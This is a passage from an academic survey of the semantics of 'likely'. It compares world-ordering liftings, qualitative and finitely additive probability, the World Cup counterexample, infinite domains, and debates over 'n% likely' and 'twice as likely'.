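| {a, b} and {b, c} | {a, b} is more likely | {a, b} is more likely |
| {a} and {b, c} | {a} is more likely | not comparable |
| {a} and {a, b, c, d} | equally likely | {a, b, c, d} is more likely |

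For the first pair, a can match b and b can match c, so {a, b} is at least as likely as {b, c}. The reverse fails because nothing in {b, c} ranks as high as a. For the second pair, {a} has too few worlds to match both b and c, and {b, c} has no world that can match a, so under the lifting neither set is at least as likely as the other.

The new lifting correctly leaves {a} and {b, c} unordered, because the ranking of the worlds does not determine which is more likely. If the four worlds have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then {b, c} has probability 0.5 and is more likely than {a}. If they have probabilities 0.7, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, then {b, c} has probability 0.25 and {a} is more likely. Both assignments respect the ranking, but Kratzer's rule ranks {a} above {b, c} in either case. The new lifting leaves ten of the 120 pairs of propositions unordered.

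Holliday and Icard say that a ranking of worlds contains no more information about propositions than this. A theorem of Ding and colleagues makes the idea precise. If there are finitely many worlds, the lifting makes A at least as likely as B exactly when every probability measure that respects the ranking makes A at least as probable as B.

That caution can make a sentence false even when its probability is high. The loaded die lands on 6 with probability 0.9 and on each other face with probability 0.02. If there is one world for each face, the 6 ranks first and the other five tie. "Six" has too few worlds to match the other five, and none of those five ranks as high as the 6, so "six" and "not six" are not comparable. "The die will probably land on six" is therefore false on this view.

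A defender can get the right answer by distinguishing more worlds, say 45 in which the die lands on six and one for each other face, all ranked equally. The lifting then compares 45 worlds with five. But six now has 45 times as many worlds as each other face, which is also the ratio of their probabilities, and it is hard to see what except those probabilities would justify dividing the worlds this way.

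Changing the lifting also breaks up Kratzer's unified account of modal words. As Marushak notes, I1 is arguably valid for "better", so the new lifting cannot be used for that word. A theory in Kratzer's tradition would need different liftings for likelihood and value, as well as different rankings of worlds.

### Four sentences about the World Cup

Qualitative additivity is weaker than finite additivity, but it takes some work to find a case where the difference matters. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who thought comparisons of probability more fundamental than numbers, conjectured in 1949 that there was none. On this conjecture, any complete ranking that met the four conditions would agree with some finitely additive measure. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and A. Seidenberg found a counterexample with five outcomes. Holliday and Icard turn it into sentences about the winner of the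 World Cup:

1. Argentina or England is more likely to win than China or Denmark.
2. Brazil or China is more likely to win than Argentina or Denmark.
3. Denmark is more likely to win than Argentina or China.
4. Argentina, China or Denmark is more likely to win than Brazil or England.

Nothing looks wrong with the list at first reading. But if the letters A to E stand for the five teams' probabilities of winning, the sentences require:

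A + E > C + D (sentence 1)

B + C > A + D (sentence 2)

D > A + C (sentence 3)

A + C + D > B + E (sentence 4)

The left-hand sides and the right-hand sides both add up to 2A + B + 2C + 2D + E. But if all four sentences were true, each left-hand side would be greater than its right-hand side, and the left-hand total would be greater too. So no probability assignment fits them all.

The first two inequalities imply that Brazil and England together have more than twice Denmark's probability. If Denmark has 0.2, for example, those two teams have more than 0.4 between them. By the third sentence, Argentina and China have less than 0.2 between them, so Argentina, China and Denmark together have less than 0.4. But by the fourth sentence, these three are together more likely than Brazil and England, which is impossible. The first three sentences can all be true, for instance if Denmark has 0.2,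 Argentina and China 0.05 each, and Brazil and England 0.35 each.

Qualitative additivity doesn't reveal the problem because it only removes what the two sides of a single comparison share, and no team appears on both sides of any sentence here. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's four comparisons can be part of a complete ranking of all 32 propositions that meets every condition for a direct ranking. Numbers that increase along this ranking form a qualitatively additive measure. No such example exists with fewer than five outcomes.

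The four sentences cannot all be true under the new lifting. We can assign every world a positive weight, with more weight for higher-ranked worlds and equal weight for tied worlds. If A is more likely than B under the lifting, the worlds in A must have a greater total weight than the worlds in B. All four sentences could be true only if the weights satisfied the four inequalities, and no numbers satisfy all four.

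| Theory of "at least as likely as" | Compares every pair? | Allows the four sentences together? |
|---|---|---|
| One finitely additive measure | yes | no |
| A set of finitely additive measures | not always | no |
| One qualitatively additive measure | yes | yes |
| Direct ranking with the four conditions | not always | yes |
| World ordering with the new lifting | not always | no |

### Whether speakers hear a contradiction

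If speakers found the World Cup sentences clearly inconsistent, that would be evidence for finite additivity. Holliday and Icard doubt that speakers have such strong intuitions about them, and no simpler example separates the two kinds of additivity.

Examples for the rest of finite additivity are more complicated still. The logician Dana Scott stated finite additivity as a series of conditions on balanced lists. Two lists of propositions are balanced if, in every world, the same number of propositions are true in each list. The condition is that if every entry in the first list except the last is at least as likely as its counterpart in the second, then the last entry in the second list is at least as likely as its counterpart in the first. With three entries, the lists "A, B, C" and "B, C, A" give transitivity: if A is at least as likely as B, and B as C, then A is at least as likely as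 C. Conditions on lists of up to three entries yield exactly the logic of qualitatively additive measures. The World Cup sentences need lists of four. For any length, some longer pair of lists yields something new, so no stage in the series is enough for finite additivity.

A natural response is that speakers also cannot recognise a tautology with thirty clauses, yet nobody concludes from this that "and" and "or" lack their usual logic. Holliday and Icard reply that complicated tautologies follow from simple principles that speakers accept. The longer of Scott's conditions do not seem to follow from simpler ones.

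Another response is that people who accept all four sentences are reasoning badly, and fail to notice only because the combination is hard to process. To illustrate, suppose each lottery ticket names some teams and pays $100 if one of them wins, and someone holds four tickets, one for each right-hand side: "China or Denmark", "Argentina or Denmark", "Argentina or China", and "Brazil or England". Anyone who accepts the first sentence should be willing to pay a cent to swap "China or Denmark" for "Argentina or England", and likewise for the other three sentences. After four swaps, they have spent four cents on tickets that together pay exactly what the old ones would have, whichever team wins. If Argentina wins, for instance, two tickets pay out in either set.

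Holliday and Icard question whether such norms belong in a theory of meaning, since an argument about how people ought to reason goes beyond speakers' judgments about which sentences follow from which. They add that the norm is controversial. Gaifman's "hard core" goes no further than qualitative additivity, and the probability theorist Terrence Fine argued that it is unreasonable to admit only comparisons that fit an additive probability.

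The tickets seem to deserve more weight than this reply gives them, because they let speakers see the conflict without learning any probability theory. Many people would probably withdraw one of the sentences after following the swaps, much as they withdraw the answer about Linda. But the swaps assume that a ticket's value does not depend on which other tickets someone holds, and a person who rejected that assumption could keep all four sentences. Even people who withdrew a sentence might be correcting a bad betting plan rather than a misuse of "likely".

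Holliday and Icard tentatively conclude that intuitive entailments cannot justify choosing finitely additive measures over qualitatively additive ones. They do not argue that finite additivity is false of "likely", and they decline to choose among the models or to say whether the new lifting will be useful to semanticists. They also could not use the World Cup example to recommend that lifting, because it excludes the four sentences, as a probability measure does.

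### The comparison with time and height

Someone convinced that finitely additive probability is the best theory of uncertainty could build it into the semantics for that reason alone. Holliday and Icard find this position coherent, but point out that semanticists do not usually choose a theory of time for their semantics this way.

A simple language can express Scott's conditions, but that is no evidence that they belong to the meaning of "likely". Similarly, logicians can express the absence of gaps in a line with a formula that uses only "and", "not" and operators for "it will be the case" and "it was the case". The real numbers form such a line, whereas the rational numbers have a gap wherever an irrational number such as the square root of 2 would be. Holliday and Icard know of nobody who claims that the absence of gaps is part of the meaning of the English tenses. The linguist Mark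 Steedman likewise writes that the notion of time in linguistic categories is only indirectly related to clock time, let alone to modern physics.

Work on height has been similarly cautious, but tests with "completely" have also revealed structure that judgments about entailment alone would miss. The results can even outweigh beliefs about the subject. The linguist Chris Kennedy argues from the oddness of "completely inexpensive" that the scale of expense has no lowest point, although most people would say that the lowest possible expense is nothing.

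Holliday and Icard therefore ask whether grammar might offer a comparable test for finite additivity, but they do not know of one. Their formal language contains "at least as likely as" and "probably" but no percentages or multiples, so their results leave open what phrases such as "twice as likely" might show about the scale.

### The exact logic of the new lifting

By 2013, Holliday and Icard had proved that the new lifting validates everything in the logic of finitely additive measures except comparability, provided that each live possibility has a probability above zero. They had not settled whether it validates any other inferences.

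In *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2021), a corrected version of a 2017 conference paper, Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard showed that, for comparisons on finite models, the new lifting validates exactly the same inferences as a semantics that uses sets of probability measures. This holds even if the ranking orders every pair of worlds.

Removing comparability from the logic of a single measure is not enough to give the logic of a set of measures. Suppose several accepted comparisons together imply that twice the probability of A is at least twice the probability of B. Every measure in the set must then make A at least as likely as B. Scott's conditions count the final comparison only once, so without comparability they can fail to yield this inference. Harrison-Trainor and colleagues use a stronger condition in which the final comparison may occur any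 number of times.

To show that the lifting validates nothing beyond this logic, Holliday and Icard convert a set of measures into a ranking of worlds. They replace each measure with one whose probabilities are fractions, then copy each world in proportion to its probability. A world with probability 2/3 gets two copies for every copy of a world with probability 1/3. Worlds from the same measure tie, and worlds from different measures are not comparable. Matching worlds within each group then gives the same results as comparing probabilities. Copying worlds also solved the problem of the loaded die. It is harmless in a proof, which only has to show that some ranking can reproduce the comparisons.

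The same paper shows that checking whether a statement in this language is consistent is NP-complete, the same class of difficulty as checking a statement built only from "and", "or" and "not". This result removes one possible reason for thinking that the logic is too demanding for speakers.

Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard (2018), in *Inferring probability comparisons*, study what follows from a partial list of comparisons that some probability measure could satisfy. They characterise the further comparisons on which all the suitable complete rankings agree. For example, the first three World Cup sentences leave many questions open, but anyone who accepts them must also accept that Brazil or England is more likely to win than Argentina, China or Denmark.

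These theorems answer Yalcin's 2010 question of whether some other lifting could get the inference patterns right. They also show that, with finitely many worlds, the new lifting and sets of probability measures validate the same inferences about what is at least as likely as what, so these patterns cannot be used to choose between them. Marushak cites Lassiter's *Epistemic Comparison, Models of Uncertainty, and the Disjunction Puzzle* (2015) in counting him among those who accept that the lifting captures this logic. That article also criticizes the lifting, but on different grounds from Marushak's own objection, which concerns infinite domains.

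### Infinitely many possibilities

Suppose we know that the number of stars is finite but can't put an upper limit on it. Then there is a possible world for each whole number. Suppose also that nothing makes one number more normal than another, so all the worlds rank equally.

The new lifting goes wrong here because an infinite set can be matched one-to-one with a larger set that contains it. Pairing every whole number n with 2n gives each number its own even partner, so "the number of stars is even" is at least as likely as a tautology. A tautology is probable, so by V11 it should be probable that the number is even. But pairing each even number with the next odd number makes "odd" at least as likely as "even". "Even" is therefore not more likely than "odd", so it isn't probable, and V11 fails. The same case is a counterexample to V13.

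Holliday and Icard had excluded such cases by assuming that there is no infinite sequence of distinct worlds in which each ranks at least as high as the one before. They defend this assumption by analogy with probability. A finitely additive measure cannot give an infinite sequence of distinct worlds positive probabilities that never decrease, because the total would exceed 1.

Marushak replies that the analogy fails because a measure can give every world in an infinite domain probability zero. Yalcin's version of the probability-scale view allows this for the dart and the points on the board. The restriction also conflicts with Kratzer's account of where rankings come from. If the context supplies no standard of normality, all worlds tie, and this should be possible even when there are infinitely many of them. A theory of meaning also should not rule out thinking that infinitely many outcomes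 are equally likely.

Lassiter has a way to avoid possibilities with probability zero. On this account, "the car is going 35 miles per hour" describes a small range of speeds around 35, which has a probability above zero. But as Marushak notes, this does not help with the stars, because "there are exactly a thousand stars" specifies a whole number, not a range.

Marushak's own alternative also has a problem. If every number of stars has probability zero, then a googol of stars (1 followed by a hundred zeros) is no more likely than 0 = 1. To prevent this, Marushak adds two requirements to P(A) ≥ P(B). For A to be at least as likely as B, A must be possible if B is, and A must hold in every live possibility if B does. With these requirements, a googol of stars is more likely than a contradiction, and V11 remains valid.

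V13 does not. "There are 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ stars" ought to be more likely than "there are 10¹¹ stars", since it covers an extra possibility. But both have probability zero, both are possible and neither is certain, so the amended rule makes them equally likely. Marushak accepts this and argues that the intuition is unreliable. Both propositions are false in the same infinite number of worlds, so they seem equally likely to be false and hence equally likely to be true.

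The amended rule also violates qualitative additivity. If we remove the 10¹¹ stars from both sides, we are comparing 10¹⁰ stars with a contradiction, and under the amended rule these are not equally likely. Marushak thus keeps V11 by giving up, in infinite cases, the principle behind the Brazil and Qatar example. That principle seems at least as secure as any intuition about infinitely many stars.

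Marushak mentions that other theories, such as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's, use conditional probabilities to rank possibilities of probability zero. In *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, Thong (2023) presents a counterexample to Easwaran's proposal and to related ones by de Finetti and Alan Hájek.

A defender of the lifting might deny that a fair lottery over infinitely many outcomes makes sense. Some philosophers do so because such a lottery violates countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite sequences of outcomes. But *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* (DiBella 2022) shows that a version of their argument without numbers would also rule out continuous uniform distributions, which few people who work with probability would give up. Such a distribution describes, for example, a dart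 that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board.

### Replies that change the lifting again

Ding and colleagues concede that the restriction is an "apparent weak spot". They think it debatable how much infinite models matter for natural language, but they offer several new liftings that need no restriction. The one that Ding prefers works as follows:

A is at least as likely as B if and only if finitely many worlds are in B but not in A, and we can pair each of them with its own world that is in A but not in B and ranks at least as high.

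In the stars example, any two numbers are equally likely, as Marushak wanted. A googol of stars is more likely than a contradiction, because a contradiction contains no possibility to match it. "Even" is no longer as likely as a tautology, because removing the even numbers from both leaves infinitely many odd numbers unmatched. V11 and V13 both hold. The lifting agrees with some set of measures whose values may include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. A related lifting in the same work agrees with sets of ordinary real-valued measures, but on a flat infinite ranking it again makes a googol of stars no more likely than a contradiction.

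The preferred lifting achieves this by making very few comparisons between infinite sets. Two mutually exclusive propositions that each contain infinitely many worlds are never comparable. This is reasonable for "even" and "odd", but it also applies to "the number of stars is a multiple of a million" and "the number of stars is not a multiple of a million", and most people would call the second more likely. One could compare how densely the two sets are spread through the whole numbers, but Marushak warns that this arguably reintroduces numerical probability.

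The same feature causes trouble even for a die. A complete possible world settles everything, including the weather and the exact path of the throw, so there may be infinitely many worlds in which the die lands on one and infinitely many in which it does not. On the preferred lifting, "one" and "two or higher" are then not comparable. To get the obvious result that "two or higher" is likelier, the theory has to rank a few coarse possibilities, such as the six faces, instead of complete worlds. Yalcin's probability spaces already divide the worlds into cells in this way, and a comparative-ordering view could do the same. But it would then need to include a reason why six equal cells are the right division, and six cells are not enough for a loaded die.

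Marushak's objection does not affect theories that rank propositions directly, and Marushak sets them aside. Suzuki's *Epistemic Modals, Qualitative Probability, and Nonstandard Probability* develops one that works for any number of worlds. It requires comparability and all of Scott's conditions, so it excludes the four World Cup sentences. Every such ranking agrees with a finitely additive measure that may take infinitesimal values. In Suzuki's example, a point lies on one of the two diagonals of a rectangle, and it seems equally likely to be on either. Ordinary probability theory cannot calculate this by dividing the probability of one diagonal by the probability of both, because a line has no area and the result is 0/0. With infinitesimal probabilities, the result is 1/2. Suzuki's theory still has the drawback that Ding and colleagues identified in all direct rankings, which is that its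 conditions guarantee the right logic because they state it.

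## Percentages and ratios: "70% likely" and "twice as likely"

A ranking of propositions is enough to interpret "rain is more likely than snow". It doesn't seem enough for "rain is 70% likely" or "rain is twice as likely as snow", because a ranking contains neither percentages nor multiples. Lassiter takes such phrases as a sign that "likely" itself carries a probability scale. But the number in "70% likely" might come only from "70%", just as the number in "three cats" comes only from "three".

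### One scale for "possible", "likely" and "certain"

The oddness of "completely tall" showed that the modifiers an adjective accepts are evidence of whether its scale has ends. Lassiter relies here on a theory by Kennedy and the linguist Louise McNally, who call a scale closed if it has both a lowest and a highest degree. Proportions such as "half" and "60%" need both ends because they specify how far something is from the bottom to the top, which is why we can call a glass 60% full but can't call a person 60% tall.

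"Likely" seems to combine with percentages. Santorio and Romoli (2017), in *Probability and implicatures*, defend a version of Lassiter's view and treat "20% likely" and "100% likely" as ordinary English. They conclude that the scale for "likely" has a minimum and a maximum, as probability does.

The other half of the argument concerns how "likely" relates to "possible" and "certain". *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure* places all three on a single scale, where "possible" requires a probability above 0, "likely" requires one above a threshold set by context, and "certain" requires a probability of 1. It follows that whatever is certain is likely, and whatever is likely is possible.

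Santorio and Romoli add two observations that are consistent with "likely" and "certain" sharing a scale. "It's certain" is a good answer to "How likely is it that we will hire Mary?", whereas "She's heavy" doesn't answer "How tall is she?" It also sounds wrong to call something extremely likely but not almost certain, which makes sense if both phrases refer to the region near the top of the same scale.

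This proposal conflicts with another part of Kennedy's theory, which holds that an adjective's scale determines what kind of threshold its positive form has. If the scale has an endpoint, the positive form uses it as the threshold. Otherwise, context sets the threshold. "Full" therefore means full to the top, while the threshold for "tall" varies with context. Two adjectives with the same scale should have the same kind of threshold, but Lassiter's three words have three different kinds.

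### Klecha's objections

In *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals*, Peter Klecha defends Kennedy's rule by arguing that the three words do not share a scale.

Klecha first claims that "possible" has no degrees. In the spoken part of a large corpus of American English, comparatives made up 18% of the uses of "likely", 9% of the uses of an average gradable adjective, and 0.18% of the uses of "possible", which is close to the 0.15% for words such as "dead" and "pregnant". Lassiter had found real examples of "more possible", but people also sometimes say "more dead", and Klecha thinks both uses stretch a word that normally has no degrees.

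Santorio and Romoli accept that Lassiter's examples are weak but offer better ones, the best of which are from Italian. If Giovanni has bought a lottery ticket, one can say that it is *del tutto possibile* (entirely possible) that he will win, though very unlikely. With *ampiamente possibile* (amply possible), the same sentence sounds contradictory. *Ampiamente* seems to require a degree of possibility too high to fit with "very unlikely", which is hard to explain if possibility has no degrees. Following Lassiter, they suggest that English speakers avoid "more possible" and "60% possible" because "more likely" and "60% likely" are available.

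Klecha agrees that "certain" has degrees but argues that they are degrees of confidence. If a candidate's victory couldn't be less certain, then the candidate's defeat couldn't be less certain either. But if the victory couldn't be less likely, the defeat couldn't be *more* likely. Unlike "likely", "certain" also sounds worse with lower percentages. "95% certain" is fine, "60% certain" is doubtful and "30% certain" is bad. Of the 44 examples of "percent certain" in Klecha's search, 43 had values from 90 to 100, and the other was 80.

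One reply, which Lucas Champollion suggested and Lassiter developed, is to calculate certainty from probability using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is greatest when each answer has probability 1/2. A victory that couldn't be less certain would then have probability 1/2, and so would defeat. Certainty still depends on probability, but it is no longer the same quantity as likelihood. Lassiter's later chapter *Certainty and possibility* likewise treats the two as closely related but allows that the relation "may not be one of identity".

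Klecha argues that "likely" itself does not have a closed scale, because modifiers that should work on such a scale don't work with it. A glass can be completely full, half full or three-quarters full, but "completely likely", "half likely" and "three-quarters likely" all sound wrong. If the percentage in "50% likely" marked a position halfway up a closed scale, "half likely" should be just as good.

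Lassiter argues that most of these modifiers need both a closed scale and an adjective whose positive form means the top of the scale, as "full" does and "likely" doesn't. On his account, percentages need only the closed scale. Klecha replies that "likely" would then be the only known adjective with a closed scale and a threshold set by context, and "n%" would be the only modifier that such an adjective accepts.

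"Percent likely" is also rare. Klecha found two examples among 8,402 uses of "likely", or about one in 4,200. But "percent full" is rare too, with 12 examples among 11,760 uses of "full", or one in 980, even though nobody doubts that "full" has a closed scale. Klecha calls the search inconclusive and assumes that "n% likely" is acceptable. The count may be low just because people who want to give a figure prefer a noun, as in "a 70% chance".

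Klecha proposes that "70%" in "70% likely" is a measure phrase, like "six feet" in "six feet tall". It states a number of units rather than a proportion of the scale. Heights are measured in feet even though there is no greatest height, so having a unit of likelihood would not show that likelihood has a highest degree. The proposal would also explain why "half likely", like "half tall", is bad, since "half" names no unit.

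The comparison with feet is imperfect because a foot can be defined as the length of a particular rod, whatever other lengths exist, while one per cent has to be a hundredth of something. The only obvious candidate here is the probability of what is certain. So even if "%" is treated as a unit, the meaning of "70% likely" still involves the top of the scale, but through "70%" rather than through "likely".

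Klecha largely accepts this. In Klecha's account, "likely" measures an additive quantity closely based on Yalcin's probability spaces. The quantity lies between 0 and 1 but never reaches either, because "likely" applies only to propositions that the relevant information leaves open. Klecha's evidence is that it is odd to call a politician's re-election more likely than 2 + 2 = 5, though this may sound odd simply because the comparison is too obvious to be worth making. If "100% likely" is as normal as Santorio and Romoli think, it counts against the proposal, but Klecha could say that speakers occasionally extend the scale to include its ends.

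The entailments also hold without a shared scale. An additive measure gives an impossible proposition the lowest value, so anything above a threshold for "likely" must be possible. Klecha derives the entailment from "certain" to "likely" by suggesting that people rank by certainty only propositions they already find likely or plausible, which comes close to assuming the result.

Klecha's objections therefore support the comparative-ordering view much less than they first appear to. They weaken the inference from percentages to a closed scale, but Klecha still thinks that "likely" assigns numbers to propositions and that those numbers are additive.

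### A ranking in the word, a measure in the phrase

Paolo Santorio, who defended the closed scale with Romoli, also co-wrote *Confidence Reports*, which proposes a compromise. A draft by Cariani and colleagues develops the compromise in detail for "likely". On this account, the meaning of "likely" involves only a ranking, and a measure is added when another word or phrase in the sentence requires one.

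The analysis treats "more likely" like "more coffee". "Coffee" doesn't itself express a measure, but "more coffee" compares amounts, by volume or by weight. A bucket may contain more water than sand by volume but less by weight. This suggests that "more" supplies the measure. Cariani and colleagues want "more" to have the same meaning in "more coffee", "more likelihood" and "more likely".

One account treats what "more" measures as a state. On this account, "it is likely to snow" is true if there is a state of probability whose content is that it will snow and that state ranks high enough. States can be causes, which helps to explain sentences such as "The likelihood of snow led me to wear boots". The order of the states comes from a ranking of propositions, which has to obey qualitative additivity and orders every pair. In the simplest version, a state ranks high enough if it is above the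 state whose content is that it won't snow, but it can also be compared with rival outcomes.

"More" removes this requirement but keeps the ranking, so snow can be more likely than rain even when neither is likely. It also introduces a measure, which must assign higher degrees to higher-ranked states.

An example from the draft, with weather in place of its logical formulas, shows how this works. Tomorrow will bring snow, rain, fog or sun. Rain, fog and sun are equally likely, and snow is exactly as likely as the other three together. Only one probability measure fits this ranking. Snow is as likely as not, so it has probability 1/2, and the other three outcomes have probability 1/6 each.

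| Sentence | Cariani and colleagues | Probability-scale view | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is likely to snow." | Snow ranks above no snow. | P(snow) > t | false if t is 1/2, and false on the ranking because the two tie |
| "It is more likely to snow than to rain." | The measure that "more" brings in gives snow a higher degree than rain. | P(snow) > P(rain) | true |
| "It is 50% likely to snow." | The measure that "50%" brings in gives snow the degree 0.5. | P(snow) = 0.5 | true if the measure is the probability measure |

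The draft says that a percentage sentence "may well involve a measure function" but doesn't give a rule for such sentences. The table entry is the natural extension of the draft's rule for comparatives.

Under the compromise, the comparative-ordering view covers plain sentences such as "it is likely to snow". Someone can understand these without any numbers, which answers Kratzer's worry about how much mathematics a speaker must know. The probability-scale view covers percentages, since Cariani and colleagues accept that a ranking alone cannot model "35% likely". They also give up Kratzer's attempt to derive the ranking of propositions from a ranking of worlds, and start with a ranking of propositions instead.

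They also concede to the comparative-ordering view that the measure need not be additive. The four World Cup sentences showed that some rankings obey qualitative additivity but fit no probability measure. For those rankings, "more" has to introduce a weaker kind of measure. Cariani and colleagues think such cases are so rare that virtually all ordinary talk of likelihood involves probability measures. On their view, this is a fact about the rankings people use, and the meaning of "likely" doesn't guarantee it.

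The concession doesn't affect comparatives, because any measure that matches the ranking gives the same answer about whether snow is more likely than rain. Percentages, however, depend on which measure is used. Squaring the probabilities in the example preserves the ranking but assigns 0.25 to both snow and no snow. It would then be 25% likely to snow and 25% likely not to, and anyone who uses percentages would object that the two figures should add up to 100.

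Something else must therefore ensure that the measure is additive when a sentence contains a percentage, because the requirement to respect the ranking doesn't. Cariani and colleagues could put additivity into the meaning of "%". That would fit their general approach, because the phrase would then supply both the number and its arithmetic. It would also bring them close to Klecha, who puts the unit there.

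The published version of the paper, from 2024, keeps the full analysis of "confident" but cuts the analysis of "likely" to a sketch. In it, Cariani and colleagues say they hope to offer "some initial direction" for work on probability words. The compromise is therefore less developed than either view it stands between, and its treatment of percentages needs the most work.

### Percentages without probabilities

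Later work on "confident" gives another reason for caution about percentages. This adjective takes them too, as when Cariani and colleagues describe a forecaster as "20% confident" of rain. Goodman argues in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities* that such figures are not the person's subjective probabilities, although many philosophers assume they are and both scales run from 0 to 1.

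Suppose a track coach thinks Petra will win a race against Quinn and Rita. We can ask how likely the coach thinks it is that Quinn will win, but it is odd to ask how confident the coach is that Quinn will win, because the second question presupposes that the coach expects Quinn to win. Goodman concludes that people have degrees of confidence only in what they think is true.

On Goodman's account, the degrees also don't add up the way probabilities do. Ann is about to toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and we ask her how many tosses it will take. The answer "one" has probability 1/2, "two" has 1/4, "three" has 1/8, and so on. Goodman lists the answers from most to least probable and groups them cumulatively: "one", "one or two", "one, two or three". Ann's degree of confidence in a proposition is the probability of the largest group that guarantees it. Only the first group guarantees "not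 two", because every later group includes two. Her confidence in "not two" is therefore 0.5, the same as her confidence in "one", even though the possibility of three or more tosses raises the probability to 0.75.

Goodman's view of "confident" is not an argument against the probability-scale view of "likely", because Goodman assumes that someone who asks "how likely" is asking for a probability. But if Goodman's view is right, an adjective can take percentages without measuring an additive quantity. The case for additivity then has to rest on the inferences people draw from percentages, such as the inference from a 70% likelihood of rain to a 30% likelihood of no rain.

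### Whether "three times as likely" requires addition

We can conclude little from the fact that people accept "twice as likely" by itself. We also say that one film is twice as good as another, and on Lassiter's own account goodness isn't additive. The inferences that ratio phrases support are more informative.

Some inferences with "twice as likely" hold on any numerical scale. If Ada is twice as likely to win as Ben, and Ben is twice as likely to win as Cleo, then Ada is four times as likely to win as Cleo. The conclusion follows from multiplying the two ratios, so it would still hold if the numbers on the scale were squares of probabilities.

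Another inference does need addition. Suppose that Ada is twice as likely to win as Ben, Cleo is exactly as likely to win as Ben, and only one of them can win. It seems to follow that it is as likely that Ben or Cleo will win as that Ada will. This does follow if "twice as likely" compares probabilities, since Ben's and Cleo's probabilities add up to twice Ben's. But if it compares squared probabilities, Ada's probability is only about 1.4 times Ben's, so it is more likely that Ben or Cleo will win than that Ada will.

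This may be the kind of evidence Holliday and Icard wanted when they asked whether grammar offers a test for finite additivity. The inference is much easier to judge than the four World Cup sentences. Still, it shows only that "twice as likely" involves addition, and a supporter of the compromise can say that the addition comes from "twice", as it comes from "%" in a percentage.

The weather example confirms that a measure must do more than preserve the ranking. Snow is three times as likely as rain on the probability measure (1/2 versus 1/6), but nine times as likely on the squared measure (1/4 versus 1/36).

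We can get the right answer without numbers by saying that A is three times as likely as B if A is exactly as likely as "B₁, B₂ or B₃", where the three outcomes are mutually exclusive and each is exactly as likely as B. Snow is three times as likely as rain by this definition, because it is exactly as likely as "rain, fog or sun", and those three are equally likely. Qualitative additivity keeps the definition consistent. If we chose three other mutually exclusive outcomes, each exactly as likely as rain, their disjunction would still be exactly as likely as snow. Snow couldn't also count as twice as likely as rain, because the disjunction of three such outcomes is always more likely than the disjunction of two, as long as rain is more likely than a contradiction.

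The definition does without numbers but not without addition, since it uses "or" to put exclusive outcomes together.

Unlike length, likelihood has an upper limit. For any plank, there could be another three times as long, but if rain is 40% likely, nothing can be three times as likely, because that would be 120%. Both Lassiter's scale and Klecha's explain this, because neither goes above 1.

The definition's main weakness is that the necessary copies may not exist. Suppose a bent coin is three times as likely to land heads as tails. The coin has only two outcomes, so it can't supply three mutually exclusive outcomes that are each as likely as tails. The ranking puts heads above tails, but it would do the same if heads were only twice as likely. To tell the two cases apart without numbers, we have to compare the coin with other outcomes, such as ticket draws in a fair lottery.

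## How far an ordering fixes a number

A listener can infer something about probabilities from a speaker's ranking of outcomes, even if the speaker gives no numbers. How much the listener can infer depends on which comparisons the speaker makes and, above all, on whether any outcomes tie.

### Three candidates

Suppose an analyst makes three statements about an election. Abe is more likely to win than Bea. Bea is more likely to win than Cal. It is more likely that Bea or Cal will win than that Abe will. If a finitely additive measure fits these statements, and gives Abe, Bea and Cal the probabilities x, y and z, then:

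x > y > z

y + z > x

x + y + z = 1

As the largest of three numbers that add up to 1, x must be above 1/3. It must also be below 1/2, because y + z equals 1 − x and is greater than x. Abe's probability therefore lies between 1/3 and 1/2.

The three statements imply no narrower range for x. For any x between those limits, all three are true if we give Bea very slightly less probability than Abe and give Cal the rest. The table shows three examples.

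| Abe | Bea | Cal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.335 | 0.325 |
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The ratios vary even more than the probabilities. Abe is barely more likely to win than Cal in the top row, but about sixteen times as likely in the bottom row.

Three outcomes yield eight propositions, and the analyst's statements already settle the order of all eight. From least to most likely, they are a contradiction, Cal, Bea, Abe, "Bea or Cal", "Abe or Cal", "Abe or Bea", and a tautology. Every row of the table gives this order, so more comparisons among the candidates would not narrow the range. The analyst would have to compare these propositions with something outside the election.

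### What ties add

In the weather example from Cariani and colleagues, the ordering determines every number because snow is as likely as the other three outcomes together, and those three are equally likely. Each of these ties gives us an equation. The analyst's ordering of the candidates has only strict comparisons, which give inequalities, so we can always move a tiny amount of probability from one candidate to another without reversing any of them.

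*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* contains another ordering of four outcomes that only one probability measure fits, although no proposition in it is exactly as likely as its negation. Three of the outcomes are equally likely, and the fourth is exactly as likely as two of them together. If each of the three has probability p, the fourth has 2p and the total is 5p, so p is 1/5 and the fourth outcome has probability 2/5.

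A single tie may not be enough. Suppose the analyst now thinks that Abe is exactly as likely to win as to lose, and that Bea is still more likely to win than Cal. Abe's probability must be 1/2, but Bea's can be anything between 1/4 and 1/2. The same draft lists three assignments that share this ordering:

- 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6
- 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8
- 1/2, 2/5 and 1/10

Conditional comparisons separate one of the three assignments from the other two. On the assignment with 1/3 and 1/6, Bea's chance of winning if Abe loses is 2/3, the same as the chance that Abe or Cal will win. On the other two, the first chance is higher than the second. But those two also agree on every conditional comparison, so no ranking of the candidates' chances, conditional or otherwise, can distinguish them.

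### When a measure exists, and when there is only one

Some orderings fit no probability measure, as the four World Cup sentences showed. Scott's conditions on balanced lists rule these out, because two lists of propositions have the same total probability if each outcome belongs to as many propositions in one list as in the other. With finitely many outcomes, an ordering has a matching probability measure if and only if it meets those conditions for lists of every length, compares every pair of propositions, ranks a tautology above a contradiction, and ranks nothing below a contradiction.

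An ordering fits only one probability measure if its ties, written as equations, have a single solution when the probabilities must sum to 1. In 1976, Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti expressed this idea by imagining that we could copy outcomes and compare piles of copies. The measure is unique if the ordering leaves only one consistent way to compare all such piles. In the example where the most likely outcome has probability 2/5, five copies of that outcome tie with two copies of the full set of outcomes.

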